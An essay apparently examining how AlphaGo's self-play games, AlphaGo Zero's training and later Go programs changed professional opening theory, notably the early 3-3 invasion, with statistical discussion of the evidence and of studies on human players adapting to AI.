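The commentaries that Fan wrote with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, which Garlock reported on 12 September 2016, covered the first three games. According to the list of AlphaGo's games on the website of CWI, a Dutch research institute, all three were played on 29 February 2016, nine days before the match, and White won each. AlphaGo had five seconds a move in the first two games and one to two minutes in the third, which DeepMind titled "Freedom".

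After the Ke Jie match, Hassabis and Silver announced on 27 May 2017 a "special set" of fifty games that AlphaGo had played against itself with full-length thinking time. They had already shown some of the games to a few leading players. Shi Yue, a 9-dan and former world champion, said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017) collected Redmond's 15 video commentaries on the self-play games. That summer five more games appeared with a Chinese commentary by Fan, part of which dhu163 translated in *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*. One reader of the translation picked out the remark that AlphaGo's games with itself are a complete mess, whereas against humans it plays solidly and wins slowly.

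A game record shows the moves AlphaGo played but not how it would have answered others. *Learning from the Master*, a forum thread on the "Master" games, describes an online lecture in which Kim Jiseok reviewed his loss to the program. Someone asked whether he should have defended his influence in the centre at one point. Kim said maybe, but he wanted to know what Master would have played next. He thought he would become the strongest human player if he had a pocket AlphaGo.

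DeepMind put AlphaGo Teach online on 11 December 2017. It covers 6,000 popular opening sequences, taken from 231,000 human games and the 75 games AlphaGo had played against people. At each point it shows the moves humans play, the moves AlphaGo would play, and Black's win rate after each. Fan said it contained more than 370,000 moves and used the Master version of AlphaGo, according to Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game*. DeepMind had announced a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, two months earlier.

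DeepMind explains in the tool's instructions that AlphaGo's preferred move does not always have the highest win rate, which SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reported as a surprise. DeepMind computed each win rate with a separate search of 10 million simulations. The search is partly random, so a second run might favour a different move with a similar win rate. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point is therefore weak evidence that one move is better. The instructions don't include a figure for how much win rates vary between runs, so it is hard to say how large a gap must be to matter.

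Chang Hao, a 9-dan and world champion, told Chinese readers that the tool might not be the "standard answer" but offered a vast space to explore. Ke Jie wrote that he would learn the game from scratch. A participant in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* quotes an interview Ke gave two weeks later, after winning the Shinyao Cup, in which he complained that his opponent had learned the tool's variations by heart and that Ke could no longer get ahead in the opening. In the fifth game he deliberately left AlphaGo's lines, using moves from another program along with his own ideas. He thought that opening had not worked, and that programs would probably rate it low too.

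### "Freedom"

White's move 20 in the third self-play game looks so odd that Fan assures readers of *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* it is not a misprint. Black had set up the Chinese opening, in which a stone on the side supports stones in two neighbouring corners. An opponent who enters that area is outnumbered and usually plays lightly, from a distance. White instead attached (placed a stone directly against an enemy stone) in Black's corner. Players learn to be wary of attaching where the opponent is strong, because the exchange of moves that follows tends to make the opponent stronger still.

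Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang tried the natural replies. If Black defends the corner, White bends around Black's stone and builds influence towards the left. Black gets a lot of territory, but one stone ends up badly placed on the third line, and White's next move along the left side also attacks Black. They checked this with tewari, the technique Nie Weiping had used on game 5, by reordering the moves so that the same position came from an ordinary opening. In that order, two of Black's moves were clearly in the wrong direction. If Black blocks on the outside instead, White lives in the corner. Black's wall then faces an open left side where White has the next move, so Black will struggle to use it.

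AlphaGo, as Black, chose neither of these and quietly extended. The three professionals looked at further variations, found many of them very complex, and reached no definite conclusion about White 20. They said they would not be surprised to see the move in many future games. In his closing remarks, Fan still could not say for sure that it was a good move, only that it was inspiring.

The two champions disagreed with some of AlphaGo's moves. At move 34, almost any professional would have extended to avoid being bent around, but White invaded elsewhere. Zhou insisted that he would have extended. White won the game, but Fan says that White 126 "must be called a mistake" because it definitely lost territory and gained nothing he could find.

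Gu Li and Zhou were much surer about the position after some 80 moves. White seemed to be playing lightly and well while Black was forced to follow White around the board, and they called the game "totally one-sided". Fan then told them that AlphaGo gave White a 51.5 percent win rate. This nearly even estimate means only that Black had replied about as well as White had played, so it does not count against White 20. But it does mean that two of the best players in the world had badly overestimated White's advantage.

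AlphaGo's estimate later turned against White, giving Black a 56 percent chance of winning after move 106 and 53 percent after move 133. White then played move 136, which appeared to give away points, and the win rate began to shift, in Fan's words, "as though both sides failed to foresee this move". By the time White had connected the whole centre, White's win rate was 65 percent.

AlphaGo's predicted continuation at this point ran for 69 moves and ended in a narrow win for White. The professionals spent hours on it and worked out that without move 136, Black could later cut off three white stones on the right. Then Zhou found a way for Black to capture those stones anyway, which seemed to leave the move without a purpose. They eventually saw that White could profit from the three stones even after Black captured them. These variations are much better evidence than the win rate alone, because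 any strong enough player can play through them and look for mistakes.

### Six stones on the second line

The game in which AlphaGo crawled along the second line for four points of territory was not a self-play game, though it has sometimes been mistaken for one. Baker and Fan show AlphaGo as Black, with six stones from S8 to S13, but do not name White. Black has stones on the same six points in a game that Meng Tailing, a 6-dan professional, analysed in a commentary translated by Daniel Hu. White was Park Junghwan, whom Meng calls South Korea's number one. The CWI list gives it as number 24 of the 60 "Master" games, played online on 31 December 2016, and Park resigned after 223 moves.

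Meng remarks that a pupil who crawled like this would certainly be told off. His best explanation is that White's huge wall only looks strong, because White's group along the right side was not yet alive. The group might become a target instead of an asset, and the whole judgment depends on which it is. He admits that he has doubts about the crawl, but says it was very difficult to criticise because Master had chosen it.

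Park's loss is weak evidence that AlphaGo's strange play was good, because Master won all 60 games, including those in which it played nothing so strange. Meng names Park's move 94, played 55 moves after the last of the six stones, as the losing move. He thought Park might have done better to stop extending earlier. Against an opponent as strong as itself, AlphaGo would have had to show that the wall was weak.

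### From games to a verdict

The most direct way to compare two moves by self-play is to have the program play both sides many times from the position after each move and count the wins. In practice, most self-play happens during training. The value network of the version that beat Fan learned from games that the policy network played without looking ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, for the version that played Lee, DeepMind used fast games by the whole program, including search, and repeated the process several times. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of that paper, learned only from games against itself.

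Zero has a single network that produces both a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win, between −1 and +1. In every position of a self-play game, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and returns the share *π* of simulations that went to each move. The game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

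$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network predicted the right winner. The second, as in KataGo's training, is small when the network's move probabilities match the choices of the search, which are usually much better than the network's first guesses. The third discourages large parameters, so that the network does not just memorise the games.

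The program can learn whether a strange move works only by trying it. Zero's self-play therefore mixes random noise into the starting probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search sometimes examines moves the network rates as unlikely. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also picks moves at random in proportion to how many simulations each received. After that, it always plays the move with the most simulations. If a strange move wins more often than the network predicted, *v* rises for the positions that follow it. Later searches then give the move more simulations, which raises its probability, so it appears in more games. Once the opposing side finds a good answer, *v* falls and the move becomes less common. Professionals test new joseki in much the same way in tournaments, but over years.

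### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. After three hours it was trying to capture stones much as a human beginner does, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits used in Seoul. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89–11 against Master, which had the same design but had begun by learning from human games.

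During training, Zero found five corner sequences (joseki) that are common in professional play, without having been shown any of them. They include the small avalanche, which is full of cuts, and the simpler "attach and draw back". This is some of the best support for these joseki, because professionals and Zero arrived at them independently and by very different methods.

The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. After 10 hours of training, the most frequent was a weak one, which it later dropped. At 47 hours it was a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also used. The program later switched to a new variation, and by the end it preferred variants that human players had not known.

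These changes are weaker evidence about the quality of the abandoned joseki than they appear to be, because Silver and colleagues charted only how often each sequence occurred. A joseki needs both players to follow it, so it can become rare because one side has found a move that improves its chance of winning by a fraction of a percentage point. The frequencies therefore cannot show whether a professional who drops a joseki because Zero did is avoiding a real loss or almost none.

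DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. It picked the professional's move in 54 percent of positions from professional games, while Zero's network did so in only 49 percent after three days of training. Yet Zero beat the imitating network within its first day of training. Some of the moves on which Zero disagreed with professionals must have been better, although in many positions several moves are about equally good.

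### How many games it takes

The 89–11 score leaves no room for doubt about which program was stronger. A single opening move has a far smaller effect than the strength of the player. Suppose that one move really wins 50 percent of games and another 48 percent. The number of games needed for each move is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2500+0.2496)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

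The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good moves to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many games.

| Win rates of the two moves | Games needed for each move |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
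| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

The figure for 50 and 45 percent is higher than the 600 games calculated earlier for move 37 because the earlier calculation assumed that the two possible win rates were known and that the only uncertainty was which one applied.

A professional who played 100 serious games a year for 40 years would finish with 4,000, and few of those would contain any particular corner sequence. Even pooled, the 231,000 human games behind AlphaGo Teach come to only about 38 for each of its 6,000 sequences, if each game counts once. The players also differed in strength, and strong players may have favoured some moves because they were in fashion. So before Go programs, professionals could reject a move that lowered the chance of winning by five or ten percentage points, but they could hardly detect a loss of two points from tournament results.

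A program can play enough games quickly. Zero's first training run produced about 19 games a second, so the 19,600 games for the comparison of 50 and 48 percent would take 17 minutes, though at only 0.4 seconds a move. To guard against chance, DeepMind replaced Zero's network with a new version only if the new one won more than 55 percent of 400 games. A new version that was only as good as the old one would pass this test about one time in 50, and one that truly won 52 percent would pass only about one time in ten.

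DeepMind published far too few self-play games to judge any opening. White won 38 of the fifty, but this may be misleading evidence about komi. Participants in the forum discussion of AlphaGo Teach cite a reported Black win rate of 45 percent across all of AlphaGo's self-play. If that is right, a random sample of fifty games would contain 38 or more White wins less than once in 500 tries. Either White's advantage grows when AlphaGo has more time, or the games DeepMind chose for their interesting ideas were not typical. Professionals could learn new moves from these games, but not how often the moves win.

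### Whether the evidence is circular

Playing more games reduces errors due to chance, but not errors that every game shares. In self-play, both sides use the same network and so have the same blind spots. If neither side ever considers the reply that refutes a move, the move wins its games, and training makes the network rate it more highly. Master was especially prone to this problem because, as Okun reported, it learned from the games of its own earlier versions.

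In "Freedom", the program playing both sides underestimated White until a move that neither side had foreseen was on the board. In game 4 against Lee, it underestimated the wedge until it was too late. Zero understood ladders, in which a player chases a group diagonally across the board with repeated threats to capture, only much later in its training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. Silver and colleagues had to include the matches against Fan Hui and Lee when they calculated ratings, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

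The design of self-play answers part of the objection. Both sides are trying to win, so each benefits from finding flaws in popular moves, and once one game exploits a flaw, training can carry the discovery into later games. Over millions of games, this corrects many errors. It works best for flaws that a few random departures from usual play can expose. A refutation that requires ten exact moves in a row, each of which looks bad, might never be played.

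Agreement between separately trained programs is stronger evidence, but its value depends on how independent the programs are. If two programs each judge moves correctly 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 99 percent of the time when they agree. If half of each program's errors come from a shared weakness, they are right only 94 percent of the time when they agree. Master and Zero had the same search method and network design, and the programs outsiders built later followed DeepMind's published methods. An early version of one of these, Leela Zero, missed the same wedge that AlphaGo had missed. Another, KataGo, has lost games to opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

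Master and Zero had different styles, however. Redmond noticed that Zero strongly favored territory and often invaded the large areas that Master was trying to enclose. Their agreement on an unusual move is therefore stronger evidence for it than agreement between two versions of one program would be.

AlphaGo's wins against professionals and other programs are evidence from outside its games against itself. They reflect its overall strength, so they make a favourite move more credible without confirming it. DeepMind also tested Zero's network on games it had no part in, by having it predict the winners of human professional games from positions in them. Its squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the network trained on human games and 0.25 for always answering "50 percent". (The paper states in one sentence that the human-trained network was better at this, but the error figures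 show the opposite.) Zero's judgment therefore held up beyond games between copies of itself. The test is weaker for moves like White 20, since few human games contained the positions they lead to.

Professionals could avoid this circularity by playing the moves against each other. Fan had shown an attachment of this kind at the European Go Congress in July 2016, before the games came out. According to *Fan Hui 2P* (Koshkina, 2016), AlphaGo rated it the best move in the position, and the Chinese opening might never be the same. Zhou Ruiyang, who had helped analyse White 20 without reaching a conclusion, was using an attachment against the Chinese opening in his own games by early 2017. Uberdude, in *Learning from the Master*, thought it had become Zhou's standard reply, and also pointed out that Lee Changho, one of the great champions of the 1990s, had attached there long before AlphaGo existed.

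## The early 3-3 invasion and its adoption by professionals

AlphaGo's attachment against the Chinese opening had a precedent in Lee Changho's games, but the early 3-3 invasion had much less support because players learned from textbooks to avoid it. AlphaGo used it against two professionals around New Year 2017, and by May the world's top-ranked player was playing it in almost every official game.

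### The textbook sequence

Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point at D4, in the lower left corner, and Black invades at C3. The simplest form of the old joseki has ten moves.

| Move | Point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Black | C3 | Invades the corner |
| 2 White | D3 | Blocks along the bottom |
| 3 Black | C4 | Pushes up the left side |
| 4 White | C5 | Bends round the front of Black's stones (a hane) |
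| 5 Black | B5 | Bends round White's stone in turn |
| 6 White | C6 | Extends |
| 7 Black | D2 | Plays a hane on the second line |
| 8 White | E2 | Blocks |
| 9 Black | C2 | Connects |
| 10 White | F3 | Completes a "tiger's mouth" |

Black gets the corner and the next move (called ending in sente), while White gets a wall that shuts Black in. Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), an article on a Go strategy blog, explains why players thought this was a bad result for Black so early in the game. The white stones at D3, E2 and F3 surround the empty point E3 on three sides, so White can immediately capture a black stone played there. This makes it hard for Black to achieve anything along the bottom. It also makes up for the wall's weak point at D5, where Black could cut it in two, because White is strong enough to ignore a threat to cut and settle the two halves separately.

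A wall is also worth most when the board is nearly empty, because it can influence more open space. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that players would once have ridiculed an invasion of a 4-4 stone with no other stones near it. They considered the invasion only when the usual approach moves, which start a fight for the corner from one side, were unattractive, for example because White already had stones along both sides.

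Before AlphaGo, professionals did invade at the 3-3 point when a stone on the side supported the corner. In *Low Chinese*, a forum thread from around 2014, a player asks why professionals have developed a sudden "fixation" with the 3-3 invasion against one form of the Chinese opening. AlphaGo's novelty was to invade when no stone on the side supported the corner and an ordinary approach was available.

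### The exchanges AlphaGo left out

AlphaGo stopped after move 6 and played elsewhere. It lost no turn by leaving out moves 7 to 10, because they are two black moves and two white ones, and Black moves next either way. Players had liked these exchanges because they made Black's corner safe and still let Black move first elsewhere. Lin says that everyone who had learned the joseki played them automatically, and calls this a blind spot in Go theory.

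The exchanges help White more than Black. Black secures a corner that was not in serious danger, while White gains E2 and F3, which complete the tiger's mouth. If Black omits the exchanges, White's wall is thinner along the bottom and the cut at D5 is more troublesome.

White can try to punish Black by playing in the unsettled corner. Resigning in Sente goes through White's follow-ups and finds that Black can live in every case by answering correctly. These exchanges make White thick (strong and hard to attack), but White would have been thick in the old joseki too. A further move in the corner is therefore slow for either player. Baker and Fan explain that Black can either escape along the left side or finish the joseki later, so if White prevents one, Black does the other. They concede that the corner is slightly less secure than before.

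This argument is easier to check than most arguments for changing opening theory, because a player can compare the positions after moves 6 and 10 without knowing AlphaGo's win rate. It does not prove that the invasion is better than an ordinary approach, but it removes the main reason to think the invasion is much worse.

### Master's sixty wins

Professionals first faced the new sequence in online games against "Master", an anonymous account played by AlphaGo. It played about ten games a day, with 30 games on the Tygem server followed by 30 on Fox from 1 January 2017. Gu Li, a co-founder of Fox, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first human to beat it, but nobody did.

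Master invaded an unsupported corner at move 19 of game 23, against Kim Jiseok, and at move 29 of game 36, against Gu Zihao. In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Redmond likewise counts two early invasions in 60 games. He calls them shocking because professionals all knew such an early invasion should be bad.

Master won both games, but it could have won even with a poor opening. Kim thought AlphaGo was two to three handicap stones stronger than the best humans, and closer to two.

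Morris (2017), in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*, reports the reactions of some players who lost to AlphaGo. Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" and asked what players should do when they find that their earlier choices were all wrong. The player Ali Jabarin met Ke Jie after Ke's defeat and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating that the program was too strong.

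Neither man was talking specifically about the 3-3 invasion, but professionals who had lost confidence in their inherited judgments had more reason to try moves those judgments ruled out. Gu Li soon played early shoulder hits in the Tianyuan, a Chinese title tournament, much as he had against Master. According to *Learning from the Master*, he lost in the next round to Zhou Ruiyang, who played an opening full of Master's ideas.

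Redmond counted about 40 invasions in the fifty self-play games that DeepMind published from 27 May, and said that this version of AlphaGo would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting. Since AlphaGo played both sides, it invaded about 40 times in 100 chances, about 12 times the rate of Master, which invaded twice in 60. But professionals were already using the move in tournaments before these games were published, based mainly on two fast games and their own analysis.

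### The first official games

The earliest official example in *Learning from the Master* is Park Yeonghun's invasion against Yu Zhiying on 27 March 2017, in a preliminary of the MLily Cup. It may not have been the first. Baker and Fan wrote two weeks later that at least one professional had tried the move in an official game. Lin and the forum thread together describe seven games from that spring.

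| Date in 2017 | Invader | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Park Yeonghun | Yu Zhiying | Park won |
| 27 April | Li Zhe | Li Xuanhao | Lin thought Li Zhe ahead after move 25 |
| 5 May | Ke Jie | Lee Donghoon | Ke won |
| 7 May | Zhou Ruiyang | Shin Jinseo | Zhou won |
| Early May | Ke Jie | Li Zhe | Ke won |
| 14 May | Ke Jie | Dang Yifei | Ke won |
| 16 May | Ke Jie | Li Qincheng | Ke won |

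These games show that leading professionals would risk the move in tournaments, but they are much weaker evidence that it helped them win. Lin and the forum members were looking for interesting examples, so the sample isn't representative, and the invader was often the stronger player. Suppose Ke normally won 75 percent of his games against such opponents. He would win four in a row 32 percent of the time if the invasion made no difference, and 24 percent of the time if it lowered his chance in each game to 70 percent. These probabilities are so close that his four wins do little to show whether the move was bad or neutral.

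In his last game before facing AlphaGo, Ke lost to Tan Xiao. He did not play the early 3-3 invasion in that game, and Lin could not find out why. We can't conclude much from that result either.

Professionals also had to work out the purpose of the invasion. According to Lin, their general idea at first was to give the opponent a wall, keep the next move, and use it for an extension that limited the wall's effect. This was still the traditional trade of influence for territory, but on better terms for the invader.

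Li Zhe, a Chinese 6-dan, had a more radical explanation. He said the invasion takes away the 4-4 stone's base, the space near the edge where a group can easily become safe, so the wall might then be a group that needs help. He thought an ordinary approach move put too little pressure on the 4-4 stone. In a game against Li Xuanhao, he invaded at move 7 and at move 15 placed a stone on the side, hinting at an attack on the wall. By move 25, Lin found it hard to tell which player was attacking.

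Ke's games support Li Zhe's idea to some extent. Lee Donghoon strengthened his wall at move 45, which let Ke play elsewhere. Dang Yifei also added a move to his wall, and Ke used the turn to invade another area. Li Zhe, facing his own idea, closed off the lower side to keep Ke from making the wall useless, but Ke's corner was too big. Li Qincheng tried to surround territory with his wall, although players usually learn to use a wall for attack. Ke reduced the territory and won. The wall was a burden in several of these games, though Ke might have made any opening look bad for his opponents.

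The new sequence also created problems the textbooks hadn't covered. Both players had to judge when to return to the unfinished corner. Lin thinks Ke and Li Qincheng both missed the right moment because they had so little experience of the shape. Other professionals were experimenting with ignoring the invasion altogether, which Lin found absurd but hard to rule out. Some players were claiming that the ordinary approach had been the mistake all along. Lin thought it was too early to discard the 4-4 point as an opening move.

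### Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo

A year before the match, Ke had insisted that no computer could ever outplay him, according to the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind*. He went into the first game, on 23 May 2017, with a plan borrowed from AlphaGo.

In DeepMind's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017), Ke says, "I made two fierce, targeted 3-3 moves." One was his second stone, which he placed on the 3-3 point of an empty corner. This takes the corner quickly but in a low position. Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru introduced this opening in the 1930s, and it was popular for decades before it fell out of favour. AlphaGo had revived it in the Master games. Ke's other 3-3 move invaded AlphaGo's upper left corner.

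Ke lost by half a point. Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reports that Redmond thought AlphaGo was leading from fairly early on. Kierulf thought Ke never had a real chance. DeepMind's account of the game does not estimate who was ahead after Ke's 3-3 moves.

DeepMind did release such information about game 2. According to Silver in DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo evaluated Ke's first 50 moves as virtually perfect, and its evaluation suggested he might even have come out ahead in the opening. Ke lost that game too, and he resigned the third. He had gone back to a 3-3 opening in the third game, according to a photo caption in Hassabis and Silver, so he probably did not blame that opening for his first defeat.

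Ke had praised AlphaGo before the match by copying it, and he praised it much more strongly afterwards. He said it had still been quite humanlike in 2016 but was now "like a god of Go", according to the American Go Association's *Ke Jie* (2017), and that he would treat it more as a teacher. After game 2 he called it perfect and said that human understanding of Go was very limited. He was 19 and had just lost, and AlphaGo had made mistakes in 2016, but he had changed his mind about more than one opening.

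### "No move is impossible"

In April 2017 Zhou Ruiyang told DeepMind that AlphaGo's play made players "feel more free", that no move was impossible any more and that everyone was now trying new styles. He did so himself, playing the early invasion, the attachment against the Chinese opening and the large corner enclosures that Master favoured. Shi Yue said that AlphaGo had brought many new elements to the game, and Xu Ying, a former women's world champion, said that it had made the world of Go more colourful.

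Commentators on the Ke match admired how readily AlphaGo changed plans. Hajin Lee, a former professional who commentated in English, said human players find it easy to keep playing for territory or for influence, but counterintuitive to switch between them. Stephanie Yin, her fellow commentator, said teachers always tell pupils to keep their ideas consistent. The early invasion needs the same flexibility, since the invader takes territory and may then attack the wall the opponent got in return.

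DeepMind collected most of these statements to promote its own events, so it had little reason to include sceptics. Gu Li's January post, which was not written for DeepMind, is much less cheerful. Both he and Zhou thought the old rules had lost their authority, which could be liberating or alarming. By spring, players on the forum had stopped listing games with Master's moves because there were too many, and one wrote that the large high enclosure was hardly worth mentioning.

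### How common the invasion became

Nobody seems to have published a count of early 3-3 invasions in professional games before 2017. The number must have been very low, given Redmond's remark about common knowledge and Lin's claim that, beginners aside, AlphaGo was the first to invade an unsupported 4-4 corner. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 games from the GoGoD database, but its main counts cover only the first two moves, which is too early to show these invasions.

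By October 2018, a single long variation had appeared in more than 350 recent professional games, according to *Popular long 3-3 invasion joseki* (2018). The top four entries in *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a list on an online Go forum, are all invasions. The most common occurred once every three games, and the others once every four, ten and eleven games. The list does not name its database.

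The share of games with at least one of these four sequences is between 33 and 77 percent. The rates cannot be added, because a game has four corners and may contain several of the sequences. The share would be 77 percent if no two ever occurred in the same game, and 33 percent if the rarer ones occurred only in games that also had the most common one.

A similar count covered 5,916 professional games played in 2021, taken from an unnamed collection. The two most common joseki were again 3-3 invasions, appearing in 26 and 20 percent of games, and three other invasion lines appeared in 8, 5 and 3 percent. By the same reasoning, between 26 and 62 percent of games contained at least one of the five. The two ranges overlap too much to show whether the invasion had become less common since 2019. On either count, at least a quarter of professional games contained an early 3-3 invasion, which players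 would have laughed at five years earlier.

### What the programs prefer, and what defenders gave up

Later programs discovered the invasion without the human game records used to train AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero each found a form of it in their own games. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* charts how often a 3-3 stone appeared next to an opposing 4-4 stone. The pattern was extremely rare in the first third of Leela Zero's versions, then quickly became popular. The chart does not show which stone was played first, but the analyst thinks most cases were invasions.

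In one opening position, Elf, a strong program that Facebook released in 2018, rated an ordinary approach 11.5 percentage points worse than the best play, a 3-3 invasion elsewhere. If that gap were typical, professionals could have noticed it from a few hundred tournament games, but only if some of them had been playing the invasion without the extra exchanges. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* (2017) ranks the missed invasion as the biggest blind spot in human Go.

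Programs also changed how players answer the invasion. In the AlphaGo sequence that made it famous, White extends at move 6. Black then plays elsewhere, leaving White with moderate influence but not the initiative to use it. The invasion remained in use, but Resigning in Sente reports that by 2021 this extension had largely disappeared from high-level openings because White wants something better.

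White now has three main alternatives:

- White can answer Black's hane at B5 with a second hane. This usually lets White keep the corner, while Black captures a stone on the outside and gets the next move, so the players exchange their traditional roles.
- White can extend at move 4 instead of playing a hane. If Black replies with a knight's move, an L-shaped jump, Black takes the corner and White gets the outside and the next move.
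- After the same extension, Black can push along the side instead and invite White's hane. White may then play elsewhere, and some of the continuations depend on ladders.

A fourth line, in which White plays the knight's move, offers tiny advantages but is very complex. Professionals sometimes play it, though Resigning in Sente advises amateurs to avoid it.

Leela Zero went through a similar change in training. According to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, it discovered the simple hane about a third of the way through, played it most often at around two-thirds, and then switched to another reply.

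The extension at move 6 is the closest example of an early AI-era choice that professionals dropped, though it was the old human reply and AlphaGo had only shown how to exploit it. Another candidate is a move of Master's that Kim Jiseok tried against Mi Yuting in 2017. Kim kicked (bumped against) an approaching stone to make Mi's position inefficient. Mi attached to an approach stone that Kim already had in another corner, let him build a strong wall and then lived inside the area it faced. Kim appeared to be losing, but Uberdude, who described the game, could not tell whether the opening or Kim's later play was to blame. Professionals did not necessarily abandon the kick because of this game.

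### The Magic Sword

Players were less sure about AlphaGo's variation of the "Magic Sword", in which it pushed through to the corner and let itself be shut in. The joseki can start when a player approaches an enemy stone on the 3-4 point and the opponent pincers the approaching stone, attacking it from the other side. Players could not point to a pair of useless exchanges, as they could with the invasion, so they had to judge the wall itself.

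The player with the wall could easily waste it. In game 35 of the Master series, Jiang Weijie had the wall but left the centre to make an approach elsewhere. Redmond strongly criticised this and thought Jiang should have taken the key point in the centre, which would have attacked White's stones and naturally captured a cutting stone. He added that the fast time limit may have contributed. Uberdude suspected that one such careless move could cancel whatever advantage the wall gave. Master's win therefore doesn't show that its line was good against correct play.

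In game 41, Kim Jiseok took the wall in the same kind of wall-for-corner trade. Reviewing the game later, he regretted playing a hane at move 17 and said he would rather have cut at once, which would have given him a thicker wall. The program CrazyStone also rated the cut higher. Kim had since played Ryu Minhyung in the GS Caltex Cup, where Ryu tried to preserve his influence by playing in the centre. This may be the game that Baker and Fan mention, in which Kim adopted AlphaGo's side of the line and won.

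In February 2017 another professional, Antti Törmänen, 1-dan, pushed through to the corner against Nishioka Masao. Nishioka cut, as Kim later recommended, got the thicker wall and won. Uberdude thought Törmänen's version was already inferior to Master's, because Törmänen had earlier answered an approach on the left side that Master ignored. One win and one loss, in slightly different positions, are weak evidence of how good the move is.

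Baker and Fan wrote that both the Magic Sword line and the early invasion prove "sound on deeper inspection". Professionals have since confirmed this for the invasion by playing it in thousands of games, and programs that learned without human games also play it. The Magic Sword line has no comparable record. None of the twenty most common joseki in the 2021 count has its name, although a sequence with so many branches could be sound and still not make the list. Kim's review of his own game suggests he also knew how to make the line harder for the next player who tried it.

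## How far professional openings changed, and what changed them

By 2019 at least a third of professional games contained an early 3-3 invasion, but that figure does not show why players adopted it. They may have copied the moves AlphaGo played in 2016 and 2017, or they may have waited until they could run a strong program at home and use it to find out what was wrong with the old moves. Two teams of researchers have tried to determine which explanation is right by using a program to evaluate very large numbers of professional moves from before and after each development.

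### The gap between a player's move and the program's

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, collected 30,995 official games by 357 South Korean professionals, played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each of about 1.36 million moves, they had the open-source program Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position, and then compared its win rates for the two positions that would result:

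$$\Delta_k = V\big(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{program}})\big) - V\big(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{human}})\big)$$

Here *S<sub>k+1</sub>(a)* is the position after move *a*, and *V* is the win rate for the player who made it. If the program's move would give Black a 52 percent chance of winning and Black's actual move gives 49 percent, the gap is 3 percentage points. Over all moves, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points. The median was lower, at 1.7, because a few bad mistakes pull the average up.

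A smaller gap means a player has moved closer to the program, which is an improvement only if the program is right. The researchers checked the measure against game results. Over the first 150 moves, winners had an average gap of 3.43 percentage points and losers 3.88, a small difference in the expected direction.

The gap was small at the start of a game, grew in the middle, when groups fight and a mistake does more damage, and shrank again near the end, when few sensible moves remain. The researchers split the games into three periods, divided by the Lee match in March 2016 and Leela Zero's release on 25 October 2017. In the first 50 moves, the gap hardly changed after the match and fell markedly after the release. From move 51 to move 140, it did not visibly change after either event. Openings repeat from game to game, so players can study a position and meet it again, but a particular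 middle-game position almost never comes up twice.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each player only with his or her own earlier months, so it did not arise simply because stronger players played more of the later games. They attribute it to the information players could see. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's moves, but Leela Zero, with a display program such as Lizzie, also showed which moves it had considered, how it expected each to continue and how much win rate players would lose by playing something else. Kim Jiseok had lacked this information when he reviewed his loss to Master and wanted to know what it would have played next.

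The researchers used military service as a second test. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army can play in at most one tournament a month and have little time or computing power to study with a program. The soldiers' opening play did not improve. The table shows the estimated extra improvement of players who were not serving, with ranges calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

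| Period | Extra improvement per move, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |

Only the second estimate is clearly above zero. But the first range also includes 0.28, so the data on soldiers cannot show that AlphaGo's games had less effect than the programs did. Besides missing out on the programs, the soldiers had less time to study AlphaGo's published games or to analyse with colleagues. The monthly trend among all the players is better evidence that the change came late.

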